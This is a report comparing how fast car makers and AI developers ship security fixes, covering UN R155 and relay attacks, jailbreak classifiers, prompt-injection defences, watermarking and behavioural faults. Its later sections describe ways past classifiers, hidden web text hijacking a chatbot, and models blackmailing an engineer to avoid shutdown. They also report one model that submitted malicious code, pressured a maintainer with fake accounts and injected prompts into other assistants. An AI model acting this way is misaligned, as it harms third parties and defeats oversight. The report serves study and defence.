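Porsche kept selling the 718 and petrol Macan in Britain, and Hogg reported that Porsche would continue to sell combustion-engined versions in North America. CAR magazine expected the petrol Macan to stay on sale outside the EU until the end of 2025.

The withdrawals show that R155 has force, since companies gave up sales because of it, but they are weaker evidence of better security. The Macan left the market without anyone having to demonstrate an attack on it, and an owner who bought one in June 2024 got no new protection when sales stopped.

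Regulation 155 also unintentionally made it harder to adapt cars for disabled drivers. Conversion firms used to connect their controls to the car's electronics. REHACARE's *UN Regulation R155 complicates vehicle adaptations for accessibility* (2025) describes a car in which this connection was blocked because of the regulation, so the converter fitted small motors to the steering column to work the indicators, lights and gear selector. In May 2026 a UN working group proposed exempting some added equipment from further assessment if its own cyber risk is negligible, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

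### Does R155 require protection against relay attacks?

Annex 5 of UN Regulation 155 lists manipulation of remote keys and immobilisers as a threat, but the matching mitigation is only that companies must apply "security controls" to systems with remote access. The regulation does not mention relay attacks or require any measurement of how far away the key is.

The entries closest to relay attacks concern attackers who intercept or replay messages. For these threats, the car must verify that the messages it receives are authentic and unaltered. A relay attack passes that check because the relayed messages are genuine.

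A careful risk assessment should still identify the danger. A relay attack needs less than a day, little expertise and no secret knowledge. Even with four points for limited access and four for specialised equipment, its total on the standard's points scale is well within the range for high feasibility. The risk value would be 3 if the company rated the financial impact of losing a car as moderate, and 4 if it rated it as major. The company would then have to provide proportionate protection, but it could argue that a key with a motion sensor is enough.

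Authorities appear to have accepted weak protection in practice. ADAC could still open a large share of recent models in August 2026, two years after R155 became mandatory for all new cars in the EU, so some of those cars almost certainly had approval. ADAC's *Einführung neuer Regelungen in der WLTP-Verordnung (EU) 2017/1151 zur Verhinderung von Manipulation* (2024), a lobbying entry still current in June 2026, calls for an explicit rule that makers secure all of a vehicle's electronics to prevent keyless theft.

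Such a rule might fit better in another UN regulation, R161, which covers devices against the unauthorised use of vehicles. The responsible UN group discussed the range of keyless devices in October 2022 and agreed to return to the subject later, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on General Safety*.

### Has the delay become shorter?

None of the studies discussed so far shows that R155 has shortened the delay. Hegyi and Erdődi compared the rules' requirements but not their effects. Czekster wrote in 2025 that someone still needed to check whether manufacturers follow the standards in production.

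The information that would settle the question is in the yearly reports that companies send to the authorities and the approval documents that authorities share with one another through a secure database. R155 does not require anyone to publish these reports or documents. An authority could compare how long each company took to fix similar flaws, but outside researchers have to rely on cases that become public for other reasons.

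Those cases are not encouraging, though they are few. Some car makers had still not delivered the PerfektBlue patches in July 2025, a year after R155 became mandatory for all new cars in the EU. They may have considered this delay reasonable for an infotainment flaw. Volkswagen's data leak came to light in December 2024, when the group already needed a CSMS certificate to sell new cars in the EU. Annex 5 lists this kind of accidental exposure through administrator error. The two-hour server repair of 2026 is not evidence for the regulation either, because it concerned American systems.

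According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN workshop concluded that the main impact of R155 came from its risk assessment requirements. This is plausible, since a company has to look for weaknesses before it can fix them, but the conclusion is the regulators' impression of their own rule.

Enforcement has shown at least one gap. In March 2026 Germany reported a case in which one country's authority had certified a company's management system and another's had approved the vehicle. Germany said that this caused problems for both assessment and enforcement, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In May, Germany, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom proposed that the same authority should certify the system and approve the vehicle. A British paper had warned that this would have large consequences for companies that use several authorities. In June, associations of car makers and suppliers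 made their own proposal.

### Processes, old cars and the end of support

The main criticism of R155 is that authorities check a company's processes more thoroughly than whether its cars can resist an attack. A company can document its work well and still sell a car that thieves can open in seconds. The usual reply is that a regulation with fixed technical requirements would soon be out of date, and that companies would do no more than it demanded. The UN workshop warned against treating even Annex 5 as a checklist, because this could make the requirements less effective.

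That reply is convincing for attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but much less so for a known method such as the relay attack, which ADAC can test on every new model. A rule could require a car to stay locked when the key is 30 metres away without prescribing the radio technology.

The regulation also does little for cars that were already on the road. It applies when a maker seeks approval for a vehicle type, so most cars sold before the deadlines fall outside it. But once a type is approved, the maker must keep monitoring until no vehicle of that type is still in use.

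Car makers want to limit that duty. In *Einführung eines "End of Cybersecurity Supports (EoCSS)" in die UN ECE R155* (2025), the German car makers' association VDA calls it unworkable in practice and proposes a date after which makers would only have to watch for threats and no longer provide active support. ADAC and seven other associations rejected this in *Cybersecurity im Fahrzeugbestand sichern* (2026). They argue that makers could then decide when a sound car reaches the end of its life, while its owner bears the loss in value. Both sides have commercial interests. Several of the associations represent workshops and parts dealers that earn money from older cars.

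The length of support matters because cars last so long. In the simple fleet model, European cars range evenly in age from 0 to 25 years. If active support ended ten years after each car was sold, 60% of them would be without it, and a published attack on those cars might never lead to a fix.

Manufacturers have a point when they object to duties with no end date, because a vehicle type can stay on the road in small numbers for decades, and its suppliers may stop making the parts or maintaining the software. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in May 2026 Germany asked the UN what legal basis there is for duties that continue after production ends, and what should happen if a manufacturer goes out of business. According to ADAC's *Verhinderung einer Absenkung bzw. Befristung von Cybersecurity-Vorgaben an die Hersteller* (2026), UN bodies are discussing a shorter period during which manufacturers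 must provide security updates.

Robotaxis raise a newer problem because the company that operates them may not be the one that built them, and an attacker who broke into the operator's systems could send commands to the cars. R155 covers risks from a manufacturer's suppliers, but an operator is a customer. In April 2026, the United Kingdom proposed that manufacturers should identify the risks from operators and tell them which minimum security controls they need.

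### Britain, the United States and China

Great Britain adopted the regulation later than the EU. R155 has applied to new vehicle types there since 1 June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide by the vehicle security company VicOne.

The United States has no equivalent. It does not recognise UN type approvals, and the cybersecurity guidance from its road safety agency, NHTSA, is voluntary, as Hegyi and Erdődi note. An American buyer may still benefit from R155 if a maker uses the same electronics worldwide, but makers do not always do so, as the continued sale of older Porsches shows. American regulators can also act after a weakness becomes known, as they did in overseeing the Jeep recall.

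China's mandatory standard, GB 44495-2024, is more prescriptive than R155. It took effect for new vehicle types in January 2026 and, under its original timetable, extends in January 2028 to types already approved. Like R155, it requires a management system, but it also contains technical requirements for the vehicle and methods for testing them. Inspectors therefore have a common set of tests, whereas under R155 they mostly start from the measures each company has chosen.

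## How quickly have AI developers shipped safeguards against misuse and hijacking?

Once AI developers had a safeguard that worked, they usually shipped it within months. For jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of the delay came before that point, because nobody had a defence that held up against a determined attacker. Classifiers that screen for weapons-related requests first shipped in a product in May 2025, 22 months after researchers published an automated attack on the leading chatbots. Prompt injection was named in 2022 and still has no complete fix. Watermarking of AI-written text was delayed even though a workable technique existed from 2022, and OpenAI held its version back until a European law required one in 2026.

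### Two delays inside the adoption lag

Francillon and colleagues outlined the remedy for the relay attack when they published it, so the seven years until the first protected model were mostly a shipping delay, the time companies take to put a known fix into a product. Other weaknesses have no known fix when they become public. The wait until somebody finds one is an invention delay, and the two add up:

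adoption lag = invention delay + shipping delay

A company can ship an existing defence sooner by deciding faster or spending more, but it has less control over how long a defence takes to invent. In AI, the date when a working defence first existed is often a matter of judgement, because a defence may stop every attack in a published test and then fail against someone who has studied it.

### Jailbreaks: 22 months to the first product

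Users wrote jailbreaks by hand within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, published a method that generated jailbreaks automatically. They developed their attacks on models with public parameters, but the same attacks often worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude too. Developers could easily block the published examples, but the method could produce new ones.

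At that time, developers relied mainly on training the model itself to refuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described an additional defence built at Anthropic. One classifier reads the user's request, and another reads the answer as the model writes it. To make training examples for the classifiers, engineers first write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. It permits explanations of school chemistry, for instance, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then generates example requests and answers of both kinds, and software disguises them through translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques.

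After each token (a word or part of one), the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. To cover a new danger, engineers can change the constitution and train new classifiers without retraining the main model.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on most questions in a field. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One person seemed to have succeeded, but only because the surrounding software mistakenly kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. The OnStar flaw similarly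 arose in code that connected a component, itself sound, to the rest of the unit.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. A later version blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points, about one extra refusal per 260 requests, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. However, human testers had spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype, not the later version, so the paper did not show that a single system was both robust and practical to use.

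Anthropic first shipped such classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, four months after the paper, and only for the four kinds of weapon. About 18 months of the 22-month lag were therefore an invention delay. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI adopted a related design, in which a fast filter picks out conversations about dangerous fields such as biology and sends them to a classifier that uses more compute.

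Safeguards have since come to cover more topics. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a document on the model's abilities and risks, lists biology and cybersecurity among the fields that the extra safeguards cover.

### The second generation of classifiers

Attackers had found two ways past the earlier classifiers. They could scatter a request across harmless-looking material so that the input classifier missed it, or they could get the model to phrase its answer in terms that made sense only alongside the question, which the output classifier did not receive.

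These disguises also lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions, from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. An attacker therefore got worse advice, but Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

The repair was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. It cost half as much again to run as the earlier pair. The team then put a cheaper check in front of it, called a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of numbers the model has already computed while writing. The probe adds almost no cost and passes only about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier. For that traffic, the system combines the two results:

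final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The table shows the results of human attacks on four versions. A serious weakness is one that let an attacker get answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Version | Attack attempts | Serious weaknesses found | Weaknesses per million attempts | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Refusals on real traffic |
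|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in added computation. If the last generation added about as much as Sharma and colleagues had measured, the production system adds less than 1%. The refusal rate is 0.05%, down from 0.073% for the last generation in Cunningham and colleagues' own table. They compare it with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, which makes the fall look larger.

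The gain in robustness is also uncertain because the counts are small. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have uncovered 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the production system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

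Anthropic ran the production system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025, less than a year after the first paper.

### How much work a jailbreak takes now

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provides the best independent evidence. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the later one for certain malicious requests. The UK government says the time needed rose from minutes to several hours. The institute has still found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

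This protection varies by provider and topic. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's red team (staff who attack systems to test them), some providers' latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. Even a well-protected model could take about ten minutes to break on topics that companies had not invested in defending. A single adoption lag for "jailbreaks" would therefore be misleading, since the same product may be well defended on one topic and poorly defended on another.

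More recent results show that the best safeguards still delay experts rather than stop them. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the lab's team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

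A safeguard that takes six hours of expert work to break will deter a casual user, but the first attacker may publish the method and spare later attackers that work, as Breier and Hou found for vehicle hardware. The developer of a hosted model can at least respond by training its classifiers on the published attack.

### Two defences against prompt injection

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022. The danger grew when chatbots began to read outside material. In February 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues showed that hidden text on a web page could take control of Microsoft's Bing Chat and make it try to get personal details from the user.

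The underlying weakness resembles that of the CAN bus, where a brake unit cannot verify who sent a command. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably shows who wrote each part.

One kind of defence trains the model to rank instructions by their source. OpenAI researchers published a version called the "instruction hierarchy" in April 2024. The application developer's instructions rank above the user's, and text from web pages and tool outputs ranks lowest. The model learns from examples in which these levels conflict to follow the higher one. OpenAI shipped the method in GPT-4o mini three months after publishing it. The training makes a model less likely to obey instructions hidden in a web page or tool output, but the model may still obey them.

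The other kind limits what untrusted text can trigger, even if the model believes it. The leading example is CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in March 2025. It works in four steps:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out.
2. A second model reads the outside material and extracts what the program needs, such as an e-mail address. This model cannot use any tools.
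3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before any action with consequences, the software checks a rule, for example that a private file may go only to someone the user has named.

Hidden text can still supply a false address, but it cannot add a step to the plan, and the rule can stop the file from going to that address. CaMeL completed 77% of the simulated office tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. Somebody also has to write the rules, and the design is of little use when the user wants the assistant to do whatever a document asks. It does not prevent hidden text from distorting a summary.

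Developers have built parts of this approach into their products. In December 2025 Google announced a safeguard for the AI agent in its Chrome browser, in which a separate model approves or rejects each proposed action. That model receives a description of the action but not the web page, so text on the page cannot reach it directly. Google named CaMeL as one of its inspirations. Many agents also require the user's confirmation before making a purchase or sending an e-mail, which helps only if the user reads the request carefully.

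### Current attack rates

The remaining risk is easier to judge when companies publish how often attacks succeed. VentureBeat, covering the February 2026 release of Claude Opus 4.6, presented Anthropic as the only developer to do so in detail. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When the model used a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6% without those safeguards and 57.1% with them.

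If every attempt had the same 17.8% chance of success, independent of the others, an attacker would succeed within 20 attempts 98% of the time. The measured rate was still below 80% after 200 attempts, so the model probably resisted some scenarios almost every time and failed quickly in others. This difference matters to a company deciding which tasks to give an agent, but a single average may not show it.

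Later models resist attacks better, at least in coding. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026), citing the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that attacks that adapted to the model succeeded 0.41% of the time in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. No attacks succeeded against the earlier Opus 4.6 in a coding test, probably because that test was easier.

Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. It also reports that the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 resists such attacks better than Sonnet 4.6. These results do not show how often attacks now succeed when a model is using a computer, the setting where Opus 4.6 did worst.

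Developers do not promise a complete fix for prompt injection. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that the problem, like scams on the web, would probably never be fully solved. That view is reasonable for defences that rely on training. A design like CaMeL can guarantee that certain actions will not happen, but only for tasks where someone can write suitable rules.

### Defences that failed once attackers adapted

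Many defences have seemed to solve the problem because researchers tested them against a fixed list of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined how defences perform when attackers adapt to them. Two of the defences it covers are simple ways of arranging a model's input. Spotlighting marks part of the text with special characters to help the model distinguish trusted from untrusted material, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material to keep the model's output focused on that request.

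AgentDojo's standard attacks had a success rate as low as 1% against two defences, spotlighting and prompt sandwiching. An automated search designed to beat each defence raised the rate above 95% for both. Human attackers also found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching.

The pattern extends beyond these two. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) summarises studies in which adaptive attackers got past 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and past all eight that another team tested against injections hidden in outside material. It also notes that adaptive tests of defences for web-browsing agents remain limited.

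These results change how the delay should be measured, because much of the apparent delay in shipping defences against prompt injection was really a delay in inventing effective ones. If a developer had declined to ship spotlighting when the published success rate of attacks against it was 1%, an observer might have blamed the developer for withholding a working fix, although a determined attacker would have beaten it almost every time. Weak defences can still be worth shipping, since many attackers will not adapt to them, but their release should not count as the end of the delay.

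With the sticker attacks on road signs, laboratory tests misled in the other direction, by making the attacks look stronger than they were.

### Text watermarks: a known technique that companies held back

A watermark lets someone with the right key check whether a particular company's model probably wrote a text. For this safeguard, the delay runs from the publication of the technique rather than of an attack. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) traces the company's method to a proposal that Scott Aaronson, then a researcher at OpenAI, made in 2022.

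A language model assigns each possible next word a probability *p* and normally chooses among the words at random. In Aaronson's scheme, a secret key and the preceding words give each candidate a number *r* between 0 and 1 that looks random. The model picks the word with the largest value of

*r*<sup>1/*p*</sup>

Each word still has its original probability of being chosen, so readers notice no difference. But the chosen words tend to have high values of *r*, which anyone with the key can calculate. If two words are equally likely, for example, the model always picks the one with the higher *r*. The chosen word's *r* then averages 2/3, compared with 1/2 for words chosen without the key.

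The gap of 0.17 becomes clear only in longer texts. After 10 such choices, the average typically varies by about 0.09 through chance alone, so the gap could be luck. After 100, it varies by only 0.03. When the model is stating facts or writing computer code, often only one word is correct, so there is no choice for the watermark to influence.

OpenAI had a version of its detection tool ready by about the middle of 2023. The Decoder (2024), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in August 2024 that the company could have released it for around a year but was torn between transparency and its users' wishes. According to Willison (2024), who quotes the Journal's article, a survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023 found that people worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one. Another survey found that nearly a third of ChatGPT users would be put off by one. TechSpot reported that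 OpenAI had confirmed it had a method and was still considering it alongside alternatives.

OpenAI's public reasons were that someone could remove the mark by having another model reword the text, and that detection might stigmatise people who use ChatGPT because English is not their first language. Both concerns are legitimate. But Google published its version, SynthID-Text, in 2024 despite the same weakness against rewording. Google DeepMind tested it on part of the Gemini chatbot's traffic and found no significant change in users' ratings. By August 2026, according to Information Age, Google was watermarking most of the text its models generated.

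The other large developers acted when the law changed. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form. The law firm Bristows gives the deadlines as 2 August 2026 for new systems and 2 December 2026 for those already on the market. Breaches can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*.

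Anthropic announced its watermark on 14 August 2026 and gave the law as its reason. It applies the mark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to one region. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that support the watermark, including Claude Opus 3 from 2024, although six of the older models may not carry it reliably under non-standard settings. Anthropic therefore retrofitted models already in use within about four months of the first deadline.

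OpenAI chose a narrower rollout. In August 2026 it still described text marking as a goal. *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* (Sharma, 2026) reported in October that watermarking would start in the EU over the following weeks. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reported that businesses building on OpenAI's models could switch it on anywhere in the world. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

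Four years after Aaronson's proposal, watermarks are in products, but they are of little use to most readers, who cannot check for them. Anthropic offers its detector only to selected organisations such as regulators, researchers and fact-checkers, and OpenAI is starting with researchers. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, quotes Aaronson as "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools.

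### Has anyone measured the time to fix?

Nobody appears to have published a large-sample study of how long AI developers take to fix reported jailbreaks or prompt injections. The nearest equivalent, *Whisper Leak* (2025), follows a single flaw across many companies. The flaw lets an eavesdropper guess the topic of an encrypted chat from the size and timing of the data packets. Twenty-eight providers received reports of it in June 2025.

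OpenAI and xAI had fixed the flaw by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Other providers declined to act, and several never replied despite reminders. These four companies are only a seventh of those warned. They took two to four months to fix the flaw, and because remedies were available, most of that time was a delay in shipping. All four could change their own servers, yet they took far longer than Subaru and up to twice as long as Kia.

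The researchers who found the flaw delayed publication until November to give willing providers time to fix it. Every company received the same warning in the same month, so comparing their responses avoids one difficulty of comparing the car cases. But an eavesdropping flaw is an ordinary engineering problem with a definite repair, so we may learn little about jailbreaks from how providers handled it.

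Repair times for conventional software offer a comparison. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) examined flaws in the software packages that language-model projects use. Developers had fixed 68.9% of them before disclosure. The median time for those fixed afterwards was 25 days, or 15 days for critical flaws. *SoK*, a November 2026 survey of how language models find software flaws, drew on 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that gives companies 120 days to repair a reported flaw. The median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Because these medians are close to the limit, the deadline probably influences when companies finish.

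AI developers have also been slow to say which AI flaws they want to hear about. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined companies' disclosure policies. In 2016, researchers published the first attack that copied a model by querying it, but no company invited reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The study finds a much shorter delay for prompt injection, but it dates the first policy to March 2020. That date is probably wrong, because the term didn't exist until more than two years later.

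Researchers and developers can disagree about whether an attack succeeded, and so about when to start measuring the delay. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs came from elsewhere and the rest contained only publicly available information, according to SecurityWeek. In the OnStar case, by contrast, the researchers had clearly taken control of the car.

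### The AI cases by date

In the table, the lag to the first product runs from the first publication, except for Whisper Leak, where it runs from the private warning. For hosted models, the lag to half of the products in use depends mainly on how soon other developers also ship a defence. No case has yet reached the equivalent of "all new products", because some developers or topics still lack an effective defence. The dates for defences against prompt injection are their publication dates, and these defences may not stop every attack.

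| Case | Disclosure or publication | Defence published or ready | First product | Lag to first product | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated jailbreaks, weapons topics | July 2023 | January 2025 | May 2025, Claude Opus 4 | 22 months | Strong for selected topics; experts still break in |
| Prompt injection, trained ranking of instructions | September 2022 | April 2024 | July 2024, GPT-4o mini | 22 months | Attack rates lower, but not zero |
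| Prompt injection, limits built into the system | September 2022 | March 2025, CaMeL | Partial version announced December 2025, Chrome | About 39 months | Parts of the approach in use |
| Text watermarking | 2022 (technique, not attack) | By 2023 at OpenAI | By 2024, Google | About 2 years | Anthropic from August 2026; OpenAI in the EU from October; little public detection |
| Whisper Leak, eavesdropping on chat topics | June 2025 (private) | Remedies available in 2025 | August 2025, OpenAI and xAI | About 2 months | By November 2025, four named providers had fixed it; others had declined or not replied |

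## How quickly do findings about a model's own behaviour change deployed models?

Developers of hosted models have withdrawn a badly behaved version within days and have released models with new training within months of a finding. They took much longer to act on some faults that researchers had already described. They often cannot show that a fault is gone, because a retrained model may pass the test that exposed the fault and still misbehave in a situation that looks different.

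A model may flatter its user, misreport its work or break its instructions during an ordinary task. These faults need no attacker, unlike jailbreaks and prompt injection.

### What a repair consists of

A programmer can fix a buffer overflow by adding the missing length check. A model's tendency to flatter people comes from billions of parameters rather than a single line of code, and nobody can yet reliably find and edit the parameters responsible.

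The quickest remedy is to restore an earlier version of the model, which helps only if that version lacked the fault. A developer can also change the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that it had largely dealt with some child-safety problems this way on its own chat site and was working on them in training for future models. A new prompt takes effect at once, but businesses that build on the same model usually write their own. Retraining the model is more thorough, but it can also unintentionally change other behaviour.

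Confirming the repair is even harder. A length check rejects every oversized message, including ones nobody tested, whereas a behavioural test covers only the situations that testers tried. If a model behaves well in all of *n* independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, or 1% for 300 trials. That limit applies only to situations like those in the trials. The AI Security Institute points out that testers have to establish whether a model will misbehave given the opportunity, which is harder than establishing what it can do. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than in real use.

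### Flattery: four days and 32 months

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. In December 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, gave models a short biography that revealed the user's opinions, followed by a question. On some subjects, the largest models sided with the user in more than 90% of their answers. In October 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five leading AI assistants. They concluded that it probably arises because developers train these assistants partly on people's ratings of answers, and raters sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one.

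Eighteen months later, an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, provided an example. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, having added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* describes how the chatbot began to flatter people extravagantly, urge impulsive actions and reinforce negative emotions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April and started restoring the previous version of the model the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

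The episode lasted about four days because OpenAI ran the model on servers it could change and still had the old version. But the rollback removed only the flattery that the update had added, so users got back whatever sycophancy the earlier GPT-4o had. The four days therefore show how fast OpenAI could reverse its own mistake, but they are little evidence of how fast it acted on the research.

By then the first paper was 28 months old. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no release test for sycophancy, although some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. Before the release, OpenAI could have run questions similar to those Perez and colleagues had published, and such a test would probably have caught the fault. Goodfire, which develops tools for examining the inside of models, blames the limits of testing a model only from outside, and that may be part of the explanation.

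In August 2025, 32 months after the first paper, OpenAI released GPT-5 and reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. Developers use different tests, so these figures can't be compared with another company's.

Newer models do not always do better on related faults. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than Anthropic's other recent models. When asked in a system prompt to assert something it knew to be false, the model complied more often if it judged the harm to be low.

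### Teaching Claude why

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models from several developers worked as agents in fictional companies. Some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs, according to the technical blog ice-ice-bear (2026).

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace the fault mainly to a gap in Anthropic's safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, but in the tests the model acted through software tools. They think that the model, with little training for such a situation, relied on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous machines. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

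The Anthropic team first generated thousands of scenarios similar to the tests, kept only the responses in which the model behaved well, and trained Sonnet 4 on them. For a second dataset, they changed these responses so that the model also explained its ethical reasons. In a third, quite different dataset, a user faced a dilemma and the model only gave advice. The table shows how often the retrained models misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

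| Extra training data | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth of the text. It also did better on a broader automated audit, and this result matters more because the advice did not resemble the tests. Answer quality was crucial. Before training, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its "constitution", Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without that step, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

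In a separate experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and Haiku 4.5, released the next month, were the only products that Anthropic trained on test-like scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues credit the broader methods, along with more routine changes, for improvements since Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. The narrow fix, training on test-like scenarios, therefore shipped about three months after the June 2025 publication, and the broader one shipped after about five. Anthropic described the work publicly in May 2026, about six months after it started shipping the results. Other developers had to wait for that description unless they had found the same methods themselves.

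After the three-month repair, Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate on the original test was near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases similar to the test can leave the broader fault in place while making it harder to detect. The danger is similar to that of fixing one unsafe copying command in a car's Bluetooth software and leaving 20 others.

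### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well Claude Mythos 5, released the month before, could carry out cyberattacks. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and turned off the cyber safeguards that come with generally released models. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

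In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to an open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with a prompt injection. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

Anthropic had not predicted this from its own tests. In its June 2026 system card, it rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. When the institute later ran both models through the same simulated challenges, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 8%, though Opus 4.8 often reached its text limit before finishing.

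Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident without internet access. On long tasks, software condenses a model's earlier work into a summary so that the model can continue. The AISI team took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They let the model continue with simulated tools, and separately asked it about the attack.

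After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the team also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 often justified its actions by concluding that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited a project file written for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks even when it reached false conclusions along the way, but they could not confirm this without details of the training.

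The gap between Mythos 5's answers and its actions suggests that what it learned in conversation about right and wrong did not carry over to a long, difficult task. Anthropic had been using its broader training methods for more than six months when it released the model. *Teaching Claude Why* found that advice training carried over to a set of short fictional dilemmas, but success on those dilemmas poorly predicted how a model would behave after hours of failed attempts at a cyber challenge.

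### Do fewer attacks show a repair?

The institute tested eight models on simulated challenges covering 100 scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason given in its written reasoning.

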